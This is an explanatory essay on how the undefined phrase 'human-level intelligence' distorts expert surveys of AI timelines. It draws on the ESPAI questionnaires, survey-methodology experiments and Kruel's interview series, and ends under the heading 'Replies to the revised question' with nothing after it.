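# Survey questions about "human-level intelligence" and how unclear terms affect expert forecasts of AI

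## How AI timeline surveys work and how people answer unclear questions

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated capability, usually given as a probability distribution over years. Researchers often collect these forecasts by surveying people who publish on machine learning, asking when machines will reach a particular capability, and reporting the median answer. The surveys have often described that capability as "human-level intelligence" or something similar. The phrase has no agreed definition, but it sounds plain enough that most people would answer without asking what it covers. Two researchers whose dates are thirty years apart may disagree about the future of AI, or they may largely agree but interpret the phrase differently. An analyst can't tell which from the dates alone.

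AI timeline surveys are a form of expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for probabilities or dates in a structured way when direct data are lacking. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past cases of machines matching people across the board. Engineers and earth scientists use elicitation for a similar reason when they study very rare events, such as reactor accidents and large eruptions. Forecasters could instead extend a trend in computing power or test scores, but an expert would still have to judge which point on the trend counts as human-level intelligence. Governments, funders and research groups use the survey results in planning because they have nothing firmer, but the results are only a summary of what specialists believed when they answered.

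### Three points on a curve

A single-year forecast leaves out how sure the respondent is. Someone who answers "2050" might be nearly certain or might think the date could be off by a century. Survey designers therefore ask for several points on a curve F(t), the probability that the milestone has arrived within t years from now. F never decreases, since a milestone reached by 2040 has also been reached by 2050. Three points on F give a rough idea of both the respondent's central guess and their uncertainty.

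Survey designers can get the three points in two ways, and AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* contains both. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the long-run course of AI, and it ran ESPAI, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), by which AI Impacts means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents saw fixed probabilities and wrote down the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI existing. The rest saw fixed years and wrote down how likely it was that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. For questions about particular occupations, such as truck driver or surgeon, the fixed years were 10, 20 and 50. All respondents were told to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative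 disruption.

In principle, the two formats measure the same curve. Suppose a hypothetical respondent gives 8, 25 and 78 years for the three fixed probabilities. Those points lie on a lognormal curve, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. On that curve, the matching answers for fixed years are about 15% for 10 years, 40% for 20 and 70% for 40. A respondent who had settled beliefs and did the arithmetic would give answers close to this curve in either format. If two randomly chosen halves of a sample give systematically different curves, the difference is a wording effect, meaning that it comes from how the question is put and not from what respondents believe about the world. Three points fix the curve only loosely between the chosen values, and beyond the last one its shape depends entirely on the type of curve the analyst chose.

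### Four stages of answering

Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski divided the process of answering a survey question into four stages: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement, and reporting that judgement in the form the questionnaire allows. Their model comes from research on errors in ordinary surveys. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys*, a review of how surveys mismeasure drug use, calls it the generally accepted model of survey response.

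A machine learning researcher who is asked when "human-level intelligence" will exist first has to decide what the phrase means, and she probably does so in a second or two without noticing. Her reading affects what she recalls. If she takes the phrase to mean doing well on the written problems that clever people do well on, she will think of recent exam results, the last few systems she used, and how fast the scores went up. A colleague who takes it to mean doing any job a person can do will think of robots that struggle with laundry. Each of them then weighs this evidence, makes some allowance for surprises, and forms a rough sense of the date. Finally, they turn that sense into three numbers, rounding to fives and tens and perhaps adjusting an answer that looks inconsistent with the others. AI Impacts told its 2016 respondents that the whole seven-part questionnaire would take a median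 of 12 minutes, so none of this can have taken very long.

An undefined term affects a forecast at the first step, when the respondent interprets the question. A respondent who misreads it may still recall evidence and judge it well, but for the wrong question. The analyst receives only three numbers, which don't show how the respondent read the term. They also may not reflect the respondent's doubt about its meaning. A respondent who noticed two possible readings could give each a weight and report a mixture of the two forecasts, w·F₁(t) + (1 − w)·F₂(t), which would usually be wider than either. A respondent who noticed only one reading will report a spread that covers uncertainty about AI but not about what the question means.

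Survey designers sometimes deliberately let respondents interpret a term for themselves. In its 2016 questionnaire, AI Impacts called "progress in AI capabilities" an imprecise concept and asked about progress "as you naturally conceive of it". It also asked researchers what fraction of the way their own field had come towards "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area", without defining the phrase further. A specialist in medical imaging might answer 90% when comparing AI with a tired general practitioner, or 50% when comparing it with the best radiologist in the country.

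### Ways for a question to be unclear

A term can be unclear because it is ambiguous, with several possible meanings, and this happens even in ordinary sentences. Dogslife, an internet study of dogs and their owners, asked at registration whether anybody in the household smoked, and its organisers later visited some of the homes. According to *Validity of Internet-Based Longitudinal Study Data*, the visitors found smoking in seven households, four of which had registered as non-smoking. With some prompting, the owners explained that they only smoked outside. They may have taken "in the household" to mean inside the house, which is a reasonable reading.

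Vagueness is a different fault, in which a word has one meaning but no sharp boundary. In *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, a study in which people thought aloud while filling in a questionnaire about habits, one participant had trouble with the statement that drinking alcohol was something they did "frequently", remarking that once a week is frequent for some people and infrequent for others. The participant knew what the word meant, so a dictionary would not have helped them decide whether a weekly drink counted as frequent.

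Some questions use clear words but still can't be answered because they leave out a condition. The answer to "Can you get to the airport in half an hour?" may be yes by taxi at three in the morning and no by bus at rush hour. In conversation, people can usually infer the missing condition from the situation. A forecasting question about machines that "match humans" also leaves out conditions, such as what the machine may cost to run, how often it may fail, and whether the human in the comparison is a typical adult or a practised professional. Respondents who assume looser conditions will give earlier dates than those who assume stricter ones.

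People are especially likely to interpret abstract words in different ways. Smith, a survey researcher at the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago, reports that "big government" had four separate clusters of meaning among the public: the welfare state, corporatism, federal control and bureaucracy. "Confidence", as in confidence in institutions, also had four. The mass media often used both terms at the time. "Intelligence" seems to be the same kind of word, since people use it every day without feeling a need to define it.

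### What happens to the answers

When people interpret a word differently, the differences could cancel out and leave the overall survey estimate unchanged. Floyd Fowler tested this in 1992 with seven questions from national health surveys in which special pretests had found one or more poorly defined terms. He rewrote the questions to clarify the terms, and the estimates changed by statistically significant amounts. Unclear terms can therefore bias a result as well as make answers vary more. This type of comparison cannot establish the right answer for each person, because nobody knows the true facts of the respondents' lives.

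The best-known experiment in this literature, published by Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad in 1997, used invented facts so that the correct answers were known. *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data* describes what appears to be the same study in detail. In 43 interviews, 22 telephone interviewers from the US Census Bureau asked people in a laboratory twelve questions from large government surveys. The respondents answered from floor plans, receipts and short texts, and official definitions determined the correct answers. Half of the cases were easy, and the other half depended on the definition. One question was how many half bathrooms a house has. This is easy to answer if the floor plan shows a small room with a toilet and a sink, but if the room has only one fixture, respondents have to guess unless they know that the official definition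 requires two.

Half of the interviewers used the standardized method, reading each question as written and never explaining it. The other half could say whatever they thought would help the respondent understand the question as its designers meant it. In the easy cases, both methods gave almost perfect answers, about 97% correct for standardized interviews and 98% for flexible ones. In the unclear cases, standardized interviews gave 28% correct answers and flexible ones 87%. Conrad's *Conversational Interviewing* gives this gain as almost 60%, meaning percentage points; accuracy roughly tripled. The flexible interviews also took longer, with a median of 11.47 minutes against 3.41.

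The experimenters chose cases in which the everyday and official readings differ, so the 28% figure shows how inaccurate answers can be when they depend on a definition, but not how often such cases occur in everyday life. The contrast between the two methods is stronger evidence. Every respondent heard the same words, as standardization is meant to ensure, yet in the unclear cases most of them answered a different question from the one the designers intended.

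A later experiment took the interviewers' freedom apart to see which bit of it did the work. Conrad and Schober, in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, report the results for the unclear cases:

| What interviewers could do | Correct answers in unclear cases |
|---|---|
| Read the question and nothing else | 28% |
| Explain in their own words, if the respondent asked | 55% |
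| Read out the official definition, if the respondent asked | 59% |
| Read out the official definition, asked or unasked | 66% |
| Explain in their own words, asked or unasked | 87% |

A definition on request doubles accuracy and still leaves about four answers in ten wrong, because the request often never comes.

The effect is smaller outside the laboratory, but it persists. In *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000), interviewers asked a national sample the same ten factual questions about housing and purchases twice. The first interview was always standardized. A week later, half of the 227 respondents had another standardized interview, and half had one in which the interviewer could explain the questions. With explanation, 22% of answers changed, against 11% without. The 11% is a baseline, since people also change their answers for reasons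 unrelated to definitions. The purchases people listed after an explanation also fitted the official categories better, so improved understanding probably caused the extra changes. Conrad and Schober estimate that it was unclear how the questions applied to respondents' circumstances about 11% of the time.

People interpret even everyday words like "smoking" differently in surveys. In a laboratory study, Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad (2000) interviewed people by telephone about their smoking and their opinions on it, then gave them a questionnaire about what they had taken the words to mean. On average, respondents had misunderstood the key terms 49% of the time. A fuller account of this line of work, covering 125 respondents, reports that a respondent's concept differed from the official one in at least one feature 59% of the time. When asked whether they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes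 in their life, some people counted marijuana, pipes and cigars. Others left out cigarettes they had not bought themselves or had only taken a puff of.

Many of these departures from the definition did not affect the answer. Someone who has never smoked anything will answer the same way whether or not they think cigars count. Respondents who had misread the question changed their answer only 45% of the time when asked again with the definition included, so about a quarter of all cases involved both a misreading and a changed answer. In *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, a later analysis of 131 interviews, Schober, Suessbrick and Conrad found that 12% of respondents changed their answer to the 100-cigarette question, which determines who counts as a smoker for the rest of the questionnaire, once they had a standard definition. The researchers also found that explanations given during the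 interview did not always work, and that some left the respondent more confused.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to machine learning researchers making forecasts. The respondents in these experiments were members of the public answering factual questions, and the terms had official definitions in a government manual. Experts know the vocabulary of their field better than householders know the rule on half bathrooms, and some will notice a vague term at once. However, Conrad and Schober say that the evidence so far shows at least as much variation in how people interpret the terms of opinion questions, and a forecast of HLMI is closer to an opinion than to a count of bathrooms. Unclear cases are also likely to be more common in forecasting. Whether a floor lamp is furniture matters only for respondents who bought one, while whether "human-level" means typical or expert, and cheaply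 or at any price, matters for everyone who has to name a year.

### Why respondents seldom ask

People hardly ever ask for clarification when they are unsure what a survey question means. Conrad (2001) notes that respondents in the national telephone survey asked for it 4% of the time. This figure somewhat exaggerates their reluctance to ask, because interviewers were quick to explain without being asked, and in 56% of those cases the respondent had shown no sign of trouble. But in the smoking study, where misreadings were common, people also almost never asked about everyday terms.

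Survey respondents often don't ask what a term means, partly because most of them are not unsure. Someone who takes "cigarette" in the ordinary sense sees nothing to clarify. Respondents also naturally assume that the researcher chose words they would understand, and if they misread a question, the mistake affects the researcher rather than them. Schober, Conrad and two colleagues compared this with a task where mistakes matter to the person doing it. One group answered a web survey about a floor plan, while another searched for the rent of the same flat, where miscounting the bedrooms would lead to the wrong rent. In unclear cases, the searchers clicked for a definition of "bedroom" 47.7% of the time and the survey respondents 23.4%.

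Some people notice that a term is unclear but don't ask about it. Wording a question takes effort, and it can be embarrassing to admit not knowing what a common word means. Conrad and colleagues (2006) expected less embarrassment when a computer replaces the interviewer, and laboratory respondents do seem more inclined to ask a computer. But having a reason to ask mattered more than how easy it was to ask. In a web questionnaire, people who had been told to look up definitions to be sure they understood correctly did so in 83% of unclear cases. People who only knew that definitions were available did so in 23%, below the 47% rate of asking over the telephone. Another experiment asked how many people live in a house and added that live-in servants count. This raised the rate of clicks for the full definition from 25.0% to 42.7%, even though the respondents' imaginary households had no servants.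 Seeing an irrelevant part of the definition made people suspect that "live in" was less simple than it looked. When the part they saw did settle their case, they clicked no more than usual.

This is discouraging for expert surveys conducted by web form, where no interviewer can notice when a respondent hesitates. Experts have the same reasons as anyone else to let an unclear word pass, and AI researchers may also feel odd asking what "intelligence" means. The 2016 form did have an optional box for comments on how respondents had interpreted the timing question, but it was shown only to a random subset of them, apparently about one in ten.

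### Construct validity and accuracy

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a question measures what it is meant to measure. A timeline survey is meant to measure beliefs about a particular event. If respondents have different events in mind, the survey has low construct validity, however careful the sampling and arithmetic.

Unclear questions matter less in psychometrics, the building of psychological tests, which Strack and Schwarz contrast with survey research. A tester cares mainly whether scores correlate with some outside criterion. It does not much matter how test takers understood the items or whether they knew the concept behind them. An item about liking parties can be useful if it predicts something. Survey researchers, by contrast, assume that each respondent has a true value to report and that the answer reports it, give or take some error. Timeline surveys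 depend on this assumption, and they have no outside criterion to use instead, because the event lies in the future.

A survey can be valid even if its forecasts are inaccurate. A forecast is accurate if what it predicts happens or, for probabilities, if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A whole field could read a question in exactly the same way and be wrong by decades, and the survey would still be a valid measure of what the field believed. The reverse case, in which experts forecast well but read the question differently, causes more trouble because it is harder to see. Suppose one expert takes "human-level intelligence" to mean top marks on written professional exams and gives it a 50% chance within 5 years, while another takes it to mean the ability to do every job and gives it a 50% chance within 40 years. Each expert's probabilities may rise over time as they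 should, match their answers in the other question format, and be consistent with everything else the expert believes. Even if both prove to be good forecasters, their answers should not be averaged together, and checking the numbers alone would not reveal the problem.

In the smoking studies, the researchers could find such cases by asking the question again with the official definition and seeing who changed their answer. This worked because the people who wrote the question had a definition to give. When a survey asks about "human-level intelligence" without defining it, an analyst has no definition to check answers against and cannot tell which of the two experts misread the question.

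## What researchers take "human-level intelligence" to mean

A reader has to make at least eight choices to give "human-level intelligence" a meaning. *Human-Level AI* (AI Impacts, 2014) sets out several of them, starting from a rough definition of human-level AI as AI that can reproduce everything a human can do, approximately. Others come up in the replies of researchers who objected to the phrase.

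| Choice | Easier reading | Harder reading |
|---|---|---|
| What has to match | Competence at tasks | A mind that resembles a person's |
| Range of abilities | Strong overall, with gaps | At least as good at every ability |
| Which human | A typical adult | A practised professional, or the best expert alive |
| Kind of work | Mental work only | Physical work as well |
| Training | A system that could learn as a person does | A system that has finished learning |
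| Size of the comparison | One person | An organisation |
| Cost | Any price | No more than a human worker |
| Existence | Somebody could build it | People widely use it |

The choice of human matters most where ability varies a lot between people. A typical adult can't translate a Finnish contract into Japanese, so a machine that does it badly is already better than the typical adult but may be far worse than a professional translator. One survey on AI risk defined AGI (artificial general intelligence, a label with no agreed definition) as AI systems better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

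The forecast date for human-level intelligence can shift by decades depending on whether the term requires a system to cost about as much as a person. AI Impacts gives the example of a system that reproduces human behaviour for $10 billion a year, which some people would call human-level and others would not until its cost fell. Reducing that cost to $100,000 a year takes between 16 and 17 halvings, or about 33 years if the cost halves every two years and about 8 years if it halves every six months. AI Impacts saw some reason to expect a short gap, because few applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human. But an early system might also be much slower than a person, and AI Impacts drew no firm conclusion. Which definition is more useful depends on the question, since a system that works only at an enormous price could still alarm the public or acquire resources illegally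 but would not replace many workers.

It is also unclear what counts as reproducing a person's work. Suppose machines take over all hairdressing because they are very cheap, although every haircut is slightly worse. If lower quality disqualifies them, machines could replace every human worker without ever reaching human level. If it doesn't, the definition has to specify how much worse is too much. Buyers' preferences can't settle this, since buyers already prefer many machine-made goods to handmade ones and nobody calls those machines human-level. A definition that requires machines to win every job could also put the date off forever for a reason that has little to do with AI, since a few customers may always want a human waiter. In its definition of HLMI, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility,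 not adoption".

Respondents who take "human-level intelligence" to mean matching people at every ability are forecasting the year in which machines match the last one. Those who require only most abilities are forecasting a year near the median for all the abilities. Suppose two respondents both expect machines to match people at nine abilities by 2035 and at a tenth in 2070. The one who requires every ability would answer 2070 and the one who requires most would answer 2035 or earlier, so their forecasts would differ by at least 35 years even though they agree about each ability.

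By 2070 the machines in this example would probably be far ahead of people at the other nine abilities. AI Impacts therefore expects the first system that is human-level in the strict sense to be superhuman in practice. It rejected a looser definition, "competitive with a human", because companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and by that standard a microscope might count as superhuman. AI Impacts acknowledges that, under the strict definition, the effects people predict from human-level AI may arrive before any machine technically qualifies.

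### Replies to an undefined question

Researchers rarely have to explain how they read a survey question. An exception is a series of email interviews by Alexander Kruel, who wrote online as XiXiDu. He published them from 2011 to 2013, according to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020). Kruel, who was neither a journalist nor an academic, wanted to find out what researchers thought about risks from AI. In the original version, he asked by what year they would assign a 10%, 50% and 90% chance to "roughly human-level machine intelligence" being developed, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. He explained in a note that this condition meant no wars, no disasters, and favourable political and economic development. He did not explain "roughly human-level", so respondents had to decide for themselves what sort of machine to forecast.

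Kruel said he was contacting hundreds of researchers, and he published interviews with about three dozen. Those who replied may have had stronger opinions than those who didn't, so the interviews can't show how common each interpretation of "human-level intelligence" was. But respondents could write as much as they liked, so we can still learn from their answers how informed people interpreted the term.

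Two of the first three named respondents answered with numbers and did not explain the phrase. Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist at Sandia National Laboratories, gave 2032, 2052 and 2072. Tim Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave 20, 100 and 200 years. Kruel had also asked for a milestone after which they would expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Finin suggested passing a well-constructed, open-ended Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Rohrer had no five-year milestone, but thought human-level intelligence might be 20 years away once a robot could learn from experience in a complex, unstructured environment. Hector Levesque, who works on knowledge representation, gave no dates and chose reading comprehension at the level of a 10-year-old as his milestone. These answers are only indirect evidence of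 what each man was forecasting, since a milestone can be a step towards something quite different, but the three probably did not have the same machine in mind.

The third named respondent of the first round, Pat Hayes of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, refused to give a date because he didn't think "human-level intelligence" was a meaningful notion. AI systems had been superhuman in some ways for years, he wrote, and were sub-human, or rather non-human, in others. He objected to measuring intelligence on a single linear scale, like sea level. But if "human-level" meant an accurate copy of a human being or personality, like the computer HAL in the film *2001*, his answer was "never", because such a machine would be close to impossible to build, of no technical use, and unnecessary when there is no shortage of people. On a form with three boxes for years, he would probably have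 left them blank, and an analyst would not have learned why.

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, called "human-level intelligence" a "largely meaningless phrase". He wrote that in one sense all life on Earth has it, since every species has evolved for the same length of time and solves the problems of its own niche well. Asked for dates, he said the answer depended on what the phrase meant and how it was measured. Computers already did arithmetic better than people, he said, and some recognized patterns in images as well as people, but most AI was very bad at what people do well. He argued that an artificial brain would need a very similar evolutionary history to resemble a human one, because evolution had shaped the human brain over billions of years, at every scale from molecules up, in response to particular environments and predators.

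This is a claim about human-likeness, and even that claim is open to doubt, because the process that first produced something is not always the only way to make it. Engineers might copy the structure of a brain directly, or train a machine on records of what people say and do, which carry some of the effects of that history without repeating it. Bentley also allowed that a machine without a human-like past might be clever, though only in areas that don't necessarily resemble human intelligence. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect that machines will be slow to do a person's work. If someone who reasoned this way forecast a very late date, an analyst who saw only the date would easily mistake it for pessimism about what machines will be able to do.

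William Uther, another AI researcher, told Kruel that the question was not well specified because it assumed that intelligence was one-dimensional. Machines already played chess better than the best humans and drove roughly as well as people, he wrote, but no robot could clean up a child's messy bedroom. He joked that no child could either, which raises a fair point about the choice of human, since a machine that fails at housework could still match many people.

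Several others made a similar complaint. Nils Nilsson, a founder of the field, first wanted to split the question into the many components of intelligence, then replaced it with one about jobs. An anonymous respondent expected human-level abilities to arrive in a series, as some already had, with no single identifiable event. Another wrote that the goal had already been met by some measures and was far off by others, so an honest answer would need a short essay. This respondent expected some people to give Kruel simple answers, which he would find "confusing or confused".

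Uther also asked when in a system's life it should be compared with a human. Kruel had asked how likely it was that a "human level AGI" would rapidly improve itself, and Uther wondered whether this meant a robot that would be as smart as a 20-year-old human after 20 years of human-style training. If so, did Kruel mean the robot before or after that training? For a machine that learns at human speed, the two readings put the milestone 20 years apart. The gap shrinks if the machine learns faster, and it disappears for later copies of a system that has already learned. Part of the disagreement is over whether intelligence is the capacity to learn or the competence that results from learning, and ordinary usage covers both.

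Finally, Uther asked whether a research laboratory with 50 researchers has "above human level intelligence". If it doesn't, he wasn't sure that AI would ever have much more than human-level intelligence. If it does, he asked why laboratories had not shown runaway growth in intelligence, since clever laboratories could work on building cleverer ones. He was questioning the idea that AI would soon improve itself beyond human control, but his example also matters for timelines, because matching one scientist is a much lower bar than matching her whole laboratory. A thousand copies of a system might together do what a laboratory does although no single copy could replace one of its members. A forecaster of "human-level machine intelligence" has to decide whether the thousand copies count as one machine.

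### Rounding up to science fiction

One reader of the interviews thought the phrase itself was causing the trouble. In this reader's view, the idea of a somewhat human-like AI, taken from science fiction or naive impressions of the field, is so pervasive that even better-informed people "round up" the phrase to this cliché and then criticise the cliché. An expert who does this forecasts, or declines to forecast, an AI like HAL, while the person asking wants to know about machines that can write programs or do research.

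The replies give this some support. Hayes mentioned HAL by name, and Bentley moved from "human-level" to an artificial brain that resembles a human one without arguing for the step. Even Uther, who had complained about the wording, reasoned that a system with human-level AGI would surely behave like a human. He also remarked that he had been connected to the internet for years without becoming superhuman. An anonymous respondent dismissed the timing question because no current technique seemed likely to give "truly human-like intelligence", although Kruel had not asked about that.

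The main objections, however, don't depend on robots from films. Hayes rejected the idea of levels before offering the HAL reading as an alternative. Uther's point that intelligence has more than one dimension applies equally to a text-only program that nobody would mistake for a person. Nilsson, who had the same worry about components, went on to give three dates for a milestone of his own. Rounding up is not the whole explanation, because Hayes and Uther would still have wanted to know which abilities counted even if they had been told that the machine need not be human-like.

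Saying that the experts rounded up also implies that they missed a correct meaning, but Kruel's email did not give one. "Human-level" refers to humans, so it is reasonable to read it as "like a human", just as the dog owners who smoked only outside had a reasonable reading of "in the household". Kruel's other questions probably encouraged this reading. They asked about human extinction as a result of badly done AI, and about a system that improves itself to massive superhuman intelligence within hours or days. Respondents who looked through the whole list before starting, as people often do with an email, would have seen these scenarios, which resemble the plots of several films, before they chose a year.

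### Agreement on criteria

Researchers in general might agree more about what intelligence is than Kruel's respondents did. To test this, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. They recruited through mailing lists and social media between November 2024 and January 2025 and received 303 complete responses, most from people in natural language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and computational linguistics. They used a published collection of 72 definitions to develop ten criteria of intelligence, gave each a short working definition, and asked respondents to tick those relevant to their own use of the word.

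Respondents broadly agreed that three criteria were relevant. About 86% chose generalization, which means success with new types of data and situations. About 83% chose adaptability, which means making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks, and about 83% chose reasoning. Only 23% chose embodiment, or being situated in a physical environment. Choices hardly differed by occupation, career stage or field. The share who chose all three of the most popular criteria may be a good deal lower than the share who chose each one, since the figures imply only that it was at least about 52%. Respondents also chose from a prepared list, and it is easier to agree with a sensible item than to come up with it independently.

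Respondents agreed less on whether any machine meets the criteria. While 29% agreed that current systems based on large language models are intelligent, 40% expected that future systems using similar technology would be. About 56% of students and 48% of postdocs called the current systems intelligent, but only about 23% of senior researchers did. The three groups chose much the same criteria, so the difference must have another cause. Senior researchers may demand more reasoning before they call a system intelligent, or they may think the systems reason less well than students believe. The survey can't separate these explanations, because respondents could only mark a criterion as lacking or leave it unmarked. Between 54% and 59% marked each of the top three criteria as lacking in current systems.

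Agreement on criteria therefore shows which abilities researchers would look at, but not how much of each a system needs. "Human-level" is a claim about that amount, which Højer and colleagues did not ask about. Their respondents also don't seem to have treated "intelligent" as a lower step on the way to human level. From a list of living things and machines, more of them called ants intelligent than called current language-model systems intelligent, and those systems ranked just ahead of amoebas. Ants can't draft a letter or fix a program, so these respondents weren't using competence at human work as their standard.

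Even the agreement on criteria may be weaker than it looks. Højer and colleagues acknowledge that terms such as "reasoning" themselves lack clear definitions, so two people who ticked the same box may have meant different things. Some answers also seem poorly considered. For example, 47% did not mark embodiment as lacking in language-model systems, which have no bodies. Another 86 people started the survey but did not finish it, and many of them left after the questions about their background. Højer and colleagues suggest that even volunteers may find it hard to specify what they mean by "intelligence", though people abandon online surveys for other reasons too. The sample was mostly academic and mostly from Western countries, and people with a special interest in the topic were probably more likely to take part.

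### Disagreement about the present

Researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists, and different expectations about the future can't explain that disagreement. In October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI and machine learning, including preprints. It defined AGI as a system that can carry out a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% said that AGI already exists. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% thought it impossible.

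This was a small, informal poll. The 22.3% represents 23 of 103 respondents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. An online poll by a news outlet is unlikely to be close to random. About 44% of the respondents were in Europe, 26% in Asia and 21% in North America. The poll can't establish what share of the field thinks AGI has arrived, but it shows that published researchers can read the same definition in the same week and disagree about whether anything meets it.

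Some of that disagreement may be about the facts, since not everyone uses the newest systems or has tested them on unfamiliar tasks. The definition also left several choices open. It avoided two sources of confusion by limiting the comparison to intellectual work and setting the standard at a well-trained person. But one respondent might count ten kinds of office work as "a wide range", while another might want every desk profession. The definition included nothing about cost, or about how often a system may fail at a task and still count as able to do it. The failure rate could matter a great deal for a system that does a job well nine times and then makes an error no trained person would make.

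The poll also asked whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. 19.4% (20 people) said yes, 26.2% said they might be, and 52.4% said that a fundamental breakthrough was necessary. These answers are hard to reconcile with those to the first question, where 23 people said that AGI already exists. At least three of them must have said so without saying that current methods are enough to build it.

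## Rewriting the question around programming, engineering and science

Kruel posted his interviews on LessWrong, a community blog whose readers often discuss the risks of AI. In the second round, Bentley called the phrase "human-level intelligence" largely meaningless. The reader who thought experts were taking the phrase to mean science-fiction AI was commenting on that round, and wanted Kruel to tell the experts that he meant a system about as good as individual humans or small groups, or better, "perhaps unevenly", at activities such as programming, engineering and research.

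The reader did not explain the choice of skills, but the reason is fairly clear. Kruel had asked how likely a human-level system was to improve itself rapidly, and the ability to cook or comfort a friend has little bearing on that. Programmers, engineers and researchers build AI, so a machine that matched them could help to build its successor. Kruel later made this link explicit in his questions by mentioning AI good enough at these subjects to modify itself radically.

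"Perhaps unevenly" answers the complaint that machines are already far ahead of people at some things and far behind at others. Another commenter later wrote that respondents were right to object to a "magical matching" of several abilities at the same moment. The proposed definition sets a minimum instead, so the milestone arrives when machines reach the last skill on the list. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the years in which machines first reach the human standard at each skill, and one system can combine the skills, that year is

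T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

Taking a skill off the list can't make T later, so a respondent with consistent beliefs should never give a later year for programming, engineering and research than for everything a person can do.

The reader didn't explain "small groups of humans" either. The reader may have included groups because people usually do engineering and research in teams, and a system that runs as many copies is easier to compare with a team than with one person. But matching a group is harder than matching one person, as Uther's example of the research laboratory suggests, and the definition allowed either comparison. Kruel left the phrase out of his revised questions.

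### Competing suggestions

A second reader agreed that the phrase needed replacing and wanted a narrower substitute. This reader argued that the concept mattered most for the question about self-improvement, so Kruel could ask about a system that was as good as people at rewriting its own code and whose design also made general intelligence possible. The part about rewriting code is close to what worried Kruel, but "general intelligence" is no better defined than the phrase it was meant to replace.

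Someone else replied that most AI researchers don't treat a system's ability to improve its own source code as a benchmark, and that they would give more informative answers about a milestone they had already thought about. This commenter preferred Nilsson's question about jobs. The disagreement was over whether to ask about the event that matters most to the questioner or the one respondents know most about. A researcher who has never considered self-improving code will make up an answer on the spot, but a careful answer about some other event may be of little use to the questioner.

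Another commenter asked whether the machine had to match an average person, an average professional, or the best professional. The choice matters a lot for programming, since the average person can't program. The proposed definition also didn't specify the level of skill for engineering or research. Kruel partly fixed this in a later question about self-modification, where he specified "(professional) human-level competence", but he never did so in the question about dates.

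Another reader suggested that Kruel define the term by a test, perhaps an IQ above 100 or a pass on the Turing test. A second commenter objected that IQ tests mostly measure things a computer would already be expected to do better than people once it understood the questions. This commenter thought "human level" meant something like doing scientific research about as well as a well-trained person of average intelligence. The first replied that machines beat people on some parts of IQ tests but did not yet score well overall. A test score is easier to check than research ability, but a machine might earn the score without being able to do research.

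One commenter, who thought Nilsson's own definition was the most useful part of his reply, also suggested first asking the experts what "human-level machine intelligence" meant to them. The commenter admitted that dates from people who had the Turing test in mind would be no use to someone interested in a broader competence. Even Nilsson's dates were hard to compare with anyone else's. But the commenter thought it more important to know what people meant than to compare their numbers easily. This would have been practical with a few dozen email interviews, but a survey of thousands would need someone to read and sort all the explanations.

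One reader's rewrite kept the phrase "human-level machine intelligence" and let respondents answer "never", so that the results could be compared with the first question of a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Its next question asked about AIs as skilled as humans at technology design and general reasoning. Another commenter asked whether the two expressions were meant to be equivalent. If they were, both questions could have used the clearer one, and if not, respondents would be predicting when one kind of machine would arrive and then describing the consequences of another.

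The commenter paulfchristiano doubted whether it was worth asking about human-level AI. He suggested asking about particular inputs to the forecast, such as how much harder it would be to go from AI as good as people at engineering or programming to AI substantially better than them. For timing, he suggested asking whether and when machines would overwhelmingly outperform people at typical academic research. He also worried about Kruel's reputation with the people Kruel was writing to, and thought loaded questions could make researchers less willing to listen to serious arguments about AI risk.

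### Kruel's revisions

Writing as XiXiDu in *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI*, Kruel recalled asking LessWrong for help with his questions twice. He first asked about a letter to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who never replied. He asked again after the second round of interviews. He changed the questions both times, though he did not agree with every suggestion.

In his first attempt after the second round, he asked for the dates of machine intelligence with "roughly human-level efficient cross-domain optimization competence" instead of using the definition based on skills. This was LessWrong jargon for intelligence, roughly the ability to achieve goals in many areas without using too many resources. It probably looked precise to regular readers of the site, but a roboticist would have had to work out what counted as a domain and how to measure efficiency, and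 the wording still included "human-level". Of the people in the first four rounds, only Uther seems to have answered this version, and his published replies contain no dates.

Kruel then asked about AI "roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming". He had added mathematics to the proposed list, replaced "research" with "science", and removed "such as", which made the four skills a complete list rather than examples. He had also dropped the comparison with small groups and the words "or better, perhaps unevenly". Without that last phrase, a literal-minded respondent could still think that a machine far better than people at mathematics was not "roughly as good".

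A commenter pointed this out after the fourth round. Kruel replied that he hadn't noticed and promised to change the question. The latest version, as Gyrodiot gives it, has the missing words in brackets after "humans". The people who answered the revised question in the third and fourth rounds therefore saw it without the words that addressed the most common objection.

### Replies to the revised question

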